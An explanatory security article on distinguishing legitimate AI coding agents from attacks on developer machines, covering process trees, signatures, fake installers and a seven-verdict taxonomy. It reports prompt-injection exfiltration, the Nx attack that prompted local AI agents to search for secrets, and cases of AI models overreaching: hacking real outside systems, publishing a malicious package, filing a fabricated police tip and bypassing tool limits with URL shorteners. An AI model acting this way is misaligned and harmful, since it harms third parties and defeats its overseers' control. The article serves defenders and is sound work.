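# Telling legitimate AI coding agents from malicious activity on a developer's machine

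## What an AI agent looks like to endpoint security

AI coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, are programs that write, test and change software in response to requests typed in ordinary language. A language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands, editing code or fetching packages, and tools carry them out on the developer's machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study of 128,018 GitHub projects which estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of them already use such agents.

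AI coding agents run on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions, and much of what they do is also what an intruder does after breaking in. Both start command shells, read stored passwords and keys, download programs and install things that keep running in the background. Security software raises alerts on these actions whoever is behind them, so a security team has to decide whether it is seeing an agent's normal work or a break-in. Ignoring every alert from an approved agent is not safe. In confirmed intrusions from April to September 2026, the security company Elastic found attackers running commands through Claude Code on Windows and the ChatGPT desktop application on macOS, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*.

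### Processes, accounts and signatures

A process is, in Microsoft's simplest definition, an executing program. When one process creates another, the first is the parent and the second the child, as Microsoft's *Child Processes* sets out. The record of which process started which is the process tree, also called process lineage. A shell is a program whose job is to start other programs: it takes a typed command and runs it. Bash and zsh are common shells on macOS and Linux, PowerShell and cmd.exe on Windows. A developer who opens a terminal window, starts Claude Code and asks for a test run might produce a tree like this:

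```
Terminal
└─ zsh                 the developer's shell
   └─ claude           the agent
      └─ bash          a shell for one command
         └─ npm test   the command itself
            └─ node    the test program
```

Every process also has a user context, meaning the account and rights under which it runs. Child processes normally inherit it, so an agent and everything it starts run as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that Claude can run any command the developer could. The operating system's file permissions don't distinguish between the two, so if the developer's account can open a file of cloud passwords, the agent can too. Agents have their own controls, such as prompts asking for approval and sandboxes that restrict which files or network addresses a command can reach. But the agent's own code enforces many of these, and *AI coding agents are running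 on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) points out that such a control cannot protect against a threat with the same privileges.

In code signing, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that the operating system can check who published the file and whether anybody has altered it since. This helps against fake copies of an agent, but is less useful for judging what a genuine agent is doing, because the signature identifies only the publisher. The signature may not even come from the agent's publisher because, as Canale and Soulis note, many agents run inside general-purpose signed programs such as node.exe, which runs JavaScript, or a helper process of the editor VS Code, and those programs also run many things unrelated to AI.

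### Detection rules and the people who read the alerts

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on a computer, typically program launches, file access and network connections, and alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour. Some detections look for known malicious files. Behavioural rules trigger on what a process does, regardless of which program it is, so they can catch malware that nobody has catalogued.

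The textbook case is a document viewer or editor that starts a shell. Displaying an invoice almost never requires a command line, so when the viewer does start a shell, the most likely explanation is that the document carried an attack. A rule that flags this event works well, even if its author knows nothing about the particular attack, because the event is so rarely innocent.

An alert from such a rule goes to a security operations analyst. It usually includes the machine, the account, the process and its command line. The analyst traces the process tree to find what started the process and what it started in turn, checks the surrounding minutes, and perhaps calls the user. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it, which can mean cutting the machine off from the network. A false alarm takes a few minutes to handle, which matters little unless there are many. The Hacker News' *When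 the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, with 94.1% of them classified as noise and 5.8% as genuine security risks.

### The agent loop at operating-system level

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle from the inside, as one of the engineers at OpenAI who work on Codex. In outline:

1. The agent sends the model a prompt, which contains the developer's request along with instructions and a list of available tools.
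2. The model's reply contains either a final message or a tool call, a request for one action such as running a command.
3. If it is a tool call, the agent carries it out on the machine.
4. The agent appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The cycle ends when the model replies with a message for the developer and no further tool calls. The model only requests actions, and the agent program carries them out, as Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for people who build their own agents, explains for shell commands. The EDR's records therefore show the model only as an encrypted connection to a remote service, or show no outside traffic if the model runs locally. Every visible action belongs to the agent program or one of its descendant processes.

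Hernández and Lo Prete, threat researchers at the security company Sysdig, ran Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on instrumented machines and captured their system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one session, the agent completed five rounds of its loop in 10 seconds. In each round it started a new bash shell, which ran a single command and exited, and then the agent called the model again. The developer saw only one answer, but the operating system logged 64 execve events (execve is the Linux system call that launches a program), multiple outbound HTTPS connections and a process tree several levels deep. That is about 13 launches per round, far more than a shell and its one command; presumably the rest were helper programs that the shells and commands started.

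*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 real Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median request led to 2 tool calls, but the mean was 10.8 because one in ten requests led to 30 or more and one in a hundred to 113 or more. Running commands was the most common kind of call for both agents, and the median command in Claude Code finished in under a second. The sessions came from the research team's own work, so other developers' habits may differ. Still, an analyst who sees an agent start thirty shells in a few minutes is seeing everyday behavior.

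Short-lived shells are common but not universal. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, and on macOS and Linux it normally searches files through the shell too, so even browsing a project starts a series of shells. Anthropic's instructions for people building their own agents have the application keep one bash process alive between calls. Some tool calls start no process at all, and Canale and Soulis give file edits and web requests made inside the agent's own process as examples. Claude Code can also leave a command, such as a development server, running in the background after it has reported back.

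An agent may also launch a command that no person approved. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky, instead of asking the developer.

### Why the old premise fails

The document-viewer rule assumes that a program's code limits what it does, an assumption Hernández and Lo Prete state explicitly. Even a large word processor behaves fairly consistently, so defenders can learn its usual behavior and alert on departures from it. An agent's code sets hardly any such limit because its main function is to run whatever command the model's reply contains, so it normally has a shell as a child process.

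Watching the agent for longer does not fully solve this problem. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same software task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions, with different strategies and numbers of changed files. A baseline drawn from the first run would have described the other two poorly.

Another possible fix is a rule that flags the agent's own pattern, a script interpreter with an encrypted outbound connection and a shell among its descendants. But npm install, the everyday command for fetching JavaScript packages, also downloads over an encrypted connection and starts shells. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for an ordinary program whose processes and connections have the same pattern as an agent's. A detector that uses only the pattern must classify both the same way, so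 it either flags the twin or misses the agent. They tested this rule and a broader variant in a small test on a single Windows workstation, and both flagged every twin.

Their aim was to find agents that a company had not approved, not malicious activity. The same reasoning applies to malicious activity, but the problem is harder because an agent doing its job and the same agent doing an attacker's job can run the same program, hold the same connection and start the same shell. Behavioural rules are still useful. Hernández and Lo Prete expect many existing detections, such as those for data theft or for a shell that an outsider controls remotely, to apply to agents unchanged. But defenders can no longer infer that something is wrong just because a program started a shell.

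They argue that an agent's prompt, which changes with every interaction, determines its behaviour. They conclude that agents are more like interactive users, people sitting at a keyboard, than conventional programs. I think this is the most useful idea for an analyst to remember.

 

An analyst judges whether what a person did with a shell makes sense, not just whether the developer's account is allowed to run one. This is harder with an AI agent because it uses the developer's account, so the records show only one person. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, says that in most logs an employee's agent looks like that employee being very busy.

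### What else gets into the prompt

The developer writes only part of the prompt. In Bolin's example, the model generates a command to read a project's README, the agent runs it, and the file's text is added to the prompt for the next round. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but Hernández and Lo Prete say that no current agent robustly separates instructions from data.

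That weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider hides instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent then follows them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged case in which an agent was told to download and build a software project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. The agent was genuine, and nobody had broken into the machine.

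Agents also get tools from MCP servers, helper programs that connect to them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server commonly runs as a child process of the agent, under the same user account. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox does not cover the tools these servers supply. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

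Persistence is a change that makes a program start again after logout or reboot, which intruders use to keep their access. A development server left running in the background is not persistence, because it does not come back after a restart. Agents do sometimes create persistence, however. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes Cursor trying to write a script into the Windows startup folder, and Elastic found persistence through a LaunchAgent, a macOS file that starts a background job, on a Mac where Claude Code was in use.

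### Three kinds of signal

Suppose an alert reports that a shell has read a developer's cloud credentials. Three kinds of signal help to explain it.

Process lineage shows which program started the shell and which program started that one. A genuine agent started from the developer's terminal therefore has a different lineage from the same agent started by an unknown program.

System records alone do not contain an agent's intent, meaning what somebody asked it to do. Zheng, Yu and colleagues give the example of the request "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which may appear in those records only as file reads, a compiler run and a series of tests. Claude Code saves its prompts, tool calls and results on the developer's machine, so an investigator can often recover the request.

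Scope of access means which files, credentials and network destinations the activity reached, compared with what the task needed. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends asking the questions used for insider threats: whether the agent is reaching unusual resources, and whether its operations make sense for its role. If the developer had asked for a deployment to a test server, reading that server's key would fit the task, but reading every key in the folder would not.

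## The possible verdicts

Suppose the alert about the cloud credentials turns out to involve a genuine copy of Claude Code running under the developer's own account. An analyst who asks whether this is legitimate or malicious is asking whose goal the activity serves and whether the user and the organisation both allowed the action.

Who steered an agent is a separate question from whether the company would normally allow its action. A developer can steer an agent towards something the company forbids. An agent that nobody has hijacked can take a step that neither the developer nor the company would have agreed to, while working on an ordinary request. An outsider can steer an agent into reading a file that it reads every day for good reasons.

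### Who is steering

In most sessions, the developer directs the agent by typing a request, and the model chooses the steps. After a prompt injection, an outsider directs the agent, even though the developer started the session. An intruder can also start an agent and write its first prompt.

An overreaching agent is still working towards the developer's goal, but it has chosen a means that goes beyond what it was asked or allowed to do, so there is no outsider for the analyst to find.

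An agent's steering can change partway through a session. An agent may spend twenty minutes fixing a bug, then read an injected instruction and start collecting passwords. A verdict therefore applies to an action or a stretch of a session, and clearing an agent once does not clear its later actions.

### User approval and organisational approval

The user approves an action by requesting it, by clicking "yes" when the agent asks, or by choosing a mode that lets the agent act without asking. The organisation approves actions through its list of permitted software, its access rules and its policies on where code and data may go.

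Users can give an agent only the authority that the organisation has given them. If a developer lets an agent copy customer records to a personal storage account, the user has approved the action but the organisation has not. An action can also be allowed by the organisation without being approved by the user. A company may allow its agents to delete cloud test machines, but a developer who only asked why last month's bill was so high has not asked the agent to delete any.

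Approving a tool also doesn't mean approving everything it does. A company that buys Codex for all its engineers has approved the program but still expects it to stay out of the payroll system. Similarly, a developer who approves a command has agreed to what the command appears to do. If the command runs a script that does something else, the analyst can learn very little from the approval.

Neither the user nor the organisation can give permission on behalf of other people. A company can let its agent use the internet, but cannot authorise it to enter another company's server. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

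Sometimes a company hasn't decided whether an agent's action is allowed. Many companies, for example, will have no rule on whether an agent may read a file of test passwords, and analyzing logs won't settle the question. The analyst has to ask whoever owns the system, and should record the missing rule as the finding.

### The seven verdicts

Combining the two questions gives seven verdicts. The fourth column compares each verdict with the one analysts are most likely to confuse it with.

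| Verdict | Who is steering | Did the user and the organisation allow it? | Evidence that separates it from its nearest neighbour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved agent on its task | The developer | Both did | Unlike an overreaching agent, its steps serve the request and stay within company rules | Close the alert and note the reason |
| Unapproved agent on its user's task | The developer | The user did; the organisation has not approved the agent | Unlike an approved agent, the program or the account it uses is not on the company's list | Talk to the user, check what data left, then approve, replace or remove the agent |
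| Overreaching agent | The developer sets the goal; the agent's steps go beyond it | At least one did not | Unlike a hijacked agent, it read nothing from an outsider that asked for the step | Stop it, undo the action, tell anyone affected, narrow its access |
| Hijacked agent | An outsider, through content the agent read | Neither did | Unlike an overreaching agent, it read outside text that asked for the step | Stop it, save the session record, remove the planted text, replace exposed credentials |
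| Intruder-run agent | An outsider who started or operates the agent | Neither did | Unlike a hijacked agent, its session began with the outsider's prompt | Treat it as a break-in and find what started the agent |
| Malware posing as an agent | An outsider, with no real agent involved | Neither did | Unlike an intruder-run agent, the program fails an identity check | Treat it as malware |
| Insider acting through an agent | The user, against the organisation's interests | The user did; the organisation did not | Unlike the user of an unapproved agent, the user asked for something harmful to the organisation | Preserve the records, restrict access, involve management and legal staff |

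More than one verdict can apply. An agent that the company never approved can also follow an injected instruction, and the response should then match the more serious finding. Discovering that an agent is unapproved explains why it was missing from the software list, but not why it read the credentials.

The table covers only agents on the developer's machine, or programs pretending to be agents, but attackers also use AI in other ways. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes people who abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI lets attackers hit more targets, faster and with fewer resources. If an attacker runs the agent on a separate computer, the victim's EDR records only the commands that reach the victim's machine. The security team can handle this as an ordinary intrusion, whether or not a model chose the commands.

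### Unapproved agents and insiders

In both of these cases the user said yes and the organisation did not, and the difference lies in what the organisation objects to.

A developer who installs an agent the company has not reviewed and uses it to write tests has broken a rule about software. The risk is real because the company does not know which outside service is receiving its code. But the developer is doing the job the company pays for, and a conversation will usually resolve the matter.

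A developer who is about to join a competitor might ask an approved agent to gather the customer database and copy it to private storage. Checks on the program will find nothing wrong, because its signature is valid and it does exactly what the user requested. The evidence is in the request and the destination, so an analyst who stops after identifying the program as Claude Code will wrongly close the alert.

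The request is not conclusive either, because a prompt stored under the developer's account shows only that a person or program using that account submitted it. Before accusing an employee, the security team needs to establish that the employee was at the keyboard. In the attack on Nx, for example, the attackers wrote the prompt and ran it under each victim's account.

### An intruder-run agent: the Nx packages of August 2025

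Nx is a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the public JavaScript registry. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the attackers had exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation to steal the token Nx used to publish packages.

When a developer installed one of these versions, a script in the package ran automatically. According to Strumpflohner, it scanned the machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository through GitHub's command-line program. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* adds that the script checked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents and prompted them to do part of the search. Okta cites a researcher, McCarty, who sees this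 as a development of "living off the land", the abuse of trusted tools already on the victim's machine.

Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, calls the Nx attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search machines and steal data. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call it one of the first. They put Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week, while Strumpflohner gives about 6 million weekly installs. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner and just over five according to Kurmi.

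This chain is hard for an analyst to judge because almost everything in it was genuine. The AI tools were real copies that the developers had installed themselves, and the upload program was GitHub's own. The stolen data went to a site that developers use all day, and OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that it went into repositories under the victims' own accounts. The developer had chosen to install Nx and the company had probably approved it, but neither had agreed to what the install script did.

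The process tree reveals the attack. A developer normally starts an agent from a terminal or an editor, and a package's install script has little reason to start one. But agents install packages too. If a developer's agent had installed the malicious version of Nx, the tree could have contained the developer's legitimate session at the top and the attackers' session several levels below it. An analyst who saw Claude Code at the top and looked no further would have correctly judged that session legitimate but missed the attackers' session.

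The Nx agents were not hijacked in the sense used here. A hijacked agent is working on the developer's task when it reads an outsider's text. The Nx script opened its own session with the attackers' prompt, so the agent had no task from the developer.

Strumpflohner writes only that the script "attempted" to use the AI tools. An agent might have refused the request or failed to run, but a refusal wouldn't have made the machine safe, since the script could scan for sensitive data and upload it without a model. The verdict depends on who started the agent and why, regardless of whether it complied.

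### Overreach: what Anthropic reported in 2026

Overreach is harder to recognise because there is no attacker to find. Anthropic published two detailed accounts of it in 2026. Most of the cases come from tests, not developers' machines, so they can't establish how often overreach happens in everyday coding, but they show how an agent with an ordinary or incomplete instruction ends up doing what an intruder would do.

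Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic asked each model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. Each model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models.

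Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real, but assumed it must be part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. An unreleased research model also broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task.

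In July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and they were willing to keep going even when the result could be harmful, which it called recklessness. Part of the evidence came from showing each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the same model, without the surrounding context. Those copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

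Still, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal anything. These cases therefore fall under overreach in the table, and they are serious examples of it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything.

An agent's stated reasons are evidence, but they don't settle the verdict. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

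The October cases involve much more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting real forms, getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and using web-address shorteners to evade limits on a tool that fetches pages. What the models had been told varied a good deal:

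- **The instruction was explicit.** Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page.
- **The instructions left a gap.** The same model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but, as Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports, did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.
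- **A technical limit stood in the way.** Anthropic caps the length of web addresses in some of its fetching tools, partly to block injection attacks. Several models used free shortening services to get under the cap.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the security exercises. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. This is unrelated to the security term, and an analyst who reads both kinds of report should not confuse the two.

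Anthropic briefly mentions the case most like an endpoint alert, in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to processes to search for users' credentials. Intruders do this too, so a behavioural rule should fire on it.

In the October cases, the agent often met an obstacle just before it overreached, such as an error from a university's analysis tool, a practice form that failed to load, or a server that refused a request. Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An obstacle followed by a workaround is therefore a reason to suspect overreach, while a new instruction in a web page or file points to hijacking. But an attacker can write the injected text to look like an error message with a suggested fix, so the analyst has to read the message and check where it came from.

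### Does intent matter if the harm is the same?

A sceptic could object that these distinctions are unnecessary, since customers whose records have been leaked are no better off if the cause was an overeager agent. Public bodies have reacted in much this way to Anthropic's cases. Anthropic thought that Claude had apparently been creating example content for the homicide form, not trying to deceive anyone. But the police department, Search Engine Journal reports, stressed how serious it was for an AI system to present fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the White House described the incidents Anthropic had disclosed as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

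For containment, the objection is mostly right. The team has to stop the process, cut off its access and replace exposed credentials whoever was directing it, and should not wait for a verdict first. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar discusses an OpenAI test agent that escaped its sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He calls the incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

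The verdict still somewhat affects how much must be contained. An intruder may hold other stolen credentials and may react when one route is closed. An overreaching agent normally stops being a problem when its session ends, unless it has left something running.

Cleanup depends much more on the verdict. After overreach, the team has to find and reverse what the agent did, including on other people's systems. After a hijack, the planted text may still be in a shared repository, where the next developer's agent will read it. After an attack like Nx, ending the agent's session removes almost nothing. Strumpflohner advises victims to check their GitHub security log for unexpected repositories, revoke the GitHub program's access, refresh their tokens, clear their package caches and look for suspicious additions to their shell's startup files, such as a command that shuts down the computer. A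 team that had labelled the event "agent misbehaved" would have had no reason to take most of these steps.

The verdict also affects how much investigators can trust the records. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its security incidents, but the Nx attackers deleted the branches and workflow runs they had used to steal the publishing token.

If an agent overreached, the company that ran it is responsible for telling the people affected, even though no employee meant harm. Philadelphia police said the false tip arrived on July 18 and that Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Ghaffary reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. After a hijack or an Nx-style attack, the company may have to notify the same people, but it is also a victim. If the verdict is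 an insider, the company has to investigate an employee, and an innocent person could lose their job if the verdict is wrong.

A wrong verdict wastes the most effort in prevention. Training developers to recognise malicious packages will not stop an agent from working around a broken form. Clearer instructions reduce overreach, but only to a degree. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none without the reminder. A written rule at the start of a long session is therefore weak protection by itself, while a limit enforced outside the model, such as credentials that only work on the test server, stays in force throughout. Nx needed a different remedy, so its maintainers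 replaced their long-lived publishing tokens and now require a person to approve each release.

None of this requires an analyst to know what a model believed. Anthropic had the full transcripts and could rerun the model and examine its internal activity, yet it still described some of its evidence on that question as weak. The analyst's question about steering is easier because it concerns who started the session and where its instructions came from, which the analyst can often find in ordinary records.

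## Checking which program is running

Suppose the alert about the cloud credentials names `claude` as the parent of the shell that read them. The analyst first has to check whether the process is really Anthropic's agent. This check usually exposes malware posing as an agent, which the team can then handle as an ordinary infection. If the agent is genuine, the analyst still has to find out whether it was working for the developer, a hijacker or an intruder.

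### Why the process name is not enough

Hernández and Lo Prete found that three popular agents look quite different to the operating system. Claude Code was one executable with Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, bundled inside it. Codex CLI was a standalone program compiled from Rust, with its own path. Gemini CLI was a script run by the machine's shared copy of Node.js, so it appeared in the process table as Node, just like a web server or build tool written in JavaScript.

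Gemini CLI runs on Node, so a rule that looks for Node would match it along with every other Node program on the machine. To tell them apart, the analyst needs the command line, which includes the script that Node is running. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of known agents recognises Claude Code by its file name, signer and install path, among other things. It has none of these for Gemini CLI and relies on the command line, the npm package and the folders the agent leaves behind.

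Details of the runtime also change. The security vendor Security Arsenal (2026) reports that Claude Code has used a Rust rewrite of Bun since version 2.1.181, released on June 17, 2026. A rule that identified the agent by a quirk of the old runtime could have stopped working that day without anyone noticing.

A program's name is also easy to fake. Anyone can name a file `claude` or give a real interpreter an inconspicuous name. Canale and Soulis ran one of their test agents with a copy of Node renamed `updater.exe`, and a detection rule that relied on a list of interpreter names missed it. Renaming a file doesn't change its contents or signature, so those are better to check.

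### Signer, hash and version

Anthropic's setup documentation lists the signer of Claude Code as "Anthropic PBC" on macOS and "Anthropic, PBC" on Windows. A rule that matches the signer's name exactly needs both spellings.

The tool also has to verify the signature, not just read the name in it. Anyone can create a certificate with a vendor's name on it, and an early version of Canale and Soulis's detector would have accepted one. The corrected version checks that the signature matches the file and that the certificate leads back to an authority the machine trusts. It does this offline, so it doesn't detect when an issuer has revoked a certificate, for instance because somebody stole it.

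On Linux, Anthropic does not sign the individual program files, so the analyst needs the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash. For each release, Anthropic publishes a list of the correct hashes, called a manifest, and since version 2.1.89 it has signed that list. The check has three steps:

1. Download the manifest for the version in question and its signature.
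2. Verify the signature with Anthropic's release key, after comparing the key's own fingerprint with the published one.
3. Calculate the hash of the installed file and compare it with the manifest's entry for that operating system and processor.

Comparing hashes also works on Windows and macOS. It is more precise than checking the signer because a match identifies the particular release, not just the publisher. A mismatch needs rechecking before anyone calls it tampering, since the analyst may have used the hash for the wrong version or processor type.

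Claude Code is updated often, and copies installed with Anthropic's own installer update themselves in the background and switch to the new version the next time the developer starts the program. Developers can also choose a slower channel that runs about a week behind. A company's machines may therefore run several genuine versions with different hashes at the same time, and a fixed list of approved hashes goes out of date with the next release. Administrators can reduce the number of versions in use with a central setting that stops Claude Code from starting if its version is outside a chosen range.

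Updates also delete old versions of the program. The installer keeps the two newest, plus any that the launcher points to or that a session on the machine is still using, so an analyst who opens an alert from last month may find the file gone. If the EDR recorded the file's hash at the time, the analyst can still compare that hash with Anthropic's manifest.

### Install path, package record and configuration folder

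On macOS and Linux, Anthropic's installer puts a launcher at `~/.local/bin/claude`, which points to a folder of versions elsewhere in the developer's home folder. Malware running under the developer's account can write to both places, so the expected path is weak evidence that a program is genuine. An unexpected path is a reason to look closer, but it can be innocent, because developers can also install Claude Code through npm, Homebrew and several other package managers. Some also replace the launcher with their own script, which the updater leaves alone.

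A package manager records the name and version of what it installed. Claude Code's npm package contains the same program file as Anthropic's installer, so the hash check still applies. The name needs careful reading because attackers have published npm packages that imitate the official one.

Even the package a developer meant to install can become malicious in a later update. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes codexui-android, a third-party remote interface for Codex that worked as advertised and had more than 29,000 weekly downloads. About a month after its first release, an update on npm added code that stole developers' Codex login tokens, while the public source code on GitHub stayed clean. To clear a package like this, the analyst has to examine the version that the developer installed, from the registry that supplied it.

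Agents also leave configuration folders in the home folder, such as `~/.claude`, `~/.gemini` and `~/.codex`. A recently modified folder suggests recent use, but not necessarily by the program in the alert. Claude Code's extension for VS Code, its plugin for the JetBrains editors and the Claude desktop application all write to `~/.claude`, and any of them will recreate it if someone deletes it. On the workstation that Canale and Soulis examined, folders for Cursor, the model runner Ollama and the Comet browser remained, although none of the three was installed.

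### The remote service

An agent sends its prompts to a model, so the service that receives them is useful evidence of which program is running. Claude Code usually contacts Anthropic, but companies can also run it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which sell access to the same models. A genuine copy may therefore send its prompts to one of those services instead, and the analyst needs to know which one the company uses.

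A connection to Anthropic doesn't prove that a program is genuine. Tech Times' *Fake Claude Code Installers on 32 Live Sites Steal Developer API Keys* (2026), which reports research by the security company Straiker, describes a fake install command that sent a harmless request to Anthropic's real servers in the background while running the malware in the foreground. An analyst who looked only at the machine's list of connections would have seen the traffic that a real installation produces, so it's important to match each connection to the process that opened it.

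### Fake installers

Developers usually install Claude Code by copying a command from a web page into a terminal. Push Security's *InstallFix* describes how attackers copied Anthropic's installation page almost perfectly, changed the commands, and bought Google advertisements to place their copies above the real page. On Windows, the altered command made `cmd.exe` start `mshta.exe`, a Windows program that runs scripts from web pages. This fetched Amatera, malware that steals saved passwords and session tokens.

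Every check described so far fails here. The running programs are parts of Windows, in Windows folders, and the connection goes to a domain whose only link to Anthropic is the word "claude" in its name. There is no Claude Code file to compare with the manifest. In the Windows version that Straiker examined, there was no malware file to hash either, because the malicious code never reached the disk. An analyst therefore depends on the command line and process records that the EDR saved.

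The developer may have a genuine copy of the agent as well as the malicious program. On some of the cloned pages, any further click took the visitor to the legitimate site, so a victim could go on to install the real agent without noticing anything. Finding a correctly signed Claude Code on the machine therefore doesn't show that a command run ten minutes earlier was safe. The analyst should check what ran in the terminal just before the agent first appeared.

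This is a common attack. Straiker counted more than 88 fake installation pages, 32 of which were still live on May 14, 2026. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reported the same trick in August, with fake Codex pages for macOS. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) found it still reaching Mac users on company devices in October.

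### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not prove that a program is safe or that the expected company signed it. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes attackers who used signed files to infect Windows users looking for AI tools. A tool that checks only whether a signature is valid would pass such files, so the analyst has to compare the signer's name with the one the real publisher uses.

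Checking the signer would not have helped in the Nx attack, because the agents were genuine copies. The signature covers even less when an agent runs under `node.exe`, because the agent's script can be an unsigned text file.

Editor extensions have a similar gap because they run inside the editor's signed process. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor's notice lists versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 on Windows and macOS, while the headline of Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) names only the later one. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected.

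The extension had the right name and came from the marketplace that Cursor users normally install from, but its contents revealed that it was malicious. An analyst can therefore check when the machine installed the extension, from which marketplace, and whether its files match the official copy of the same version. A company that had approved "the Claude Code extension" without recording the source would have struggled to identify the affected machines.

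### The behavioural-twin argument

These checks take more work than recognising agents by what they do, but they are needed because malicious programs can behave the same way as legitimate agents. Canale and Soulis state formally why behaviour can't distinguish such programs.

They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Identity, ι(p), covers all text that names a product or service, such as a publisher, install path, package or host name. Behaviour, β(p), covers everything else the operating system can observe, including the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of connections. Names of generic components such as `cmd.exe` and `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show what kind of process is running but not which product it belongs to.

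Two programs a and b are behavioural twins when

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

Any detector f that uses only β receives the same input for both programs, so it must give the same answer, f(a) = f(b). If only one of the programs is an agent, that answer is wrong for one of them.

A script might keep a connection open to a model provider and send commands to a shell. If its author points it at a package registry instead, it becomes ordinary automation, but its process tree and pattern of connections stay the same and only the name of the remote service changes.

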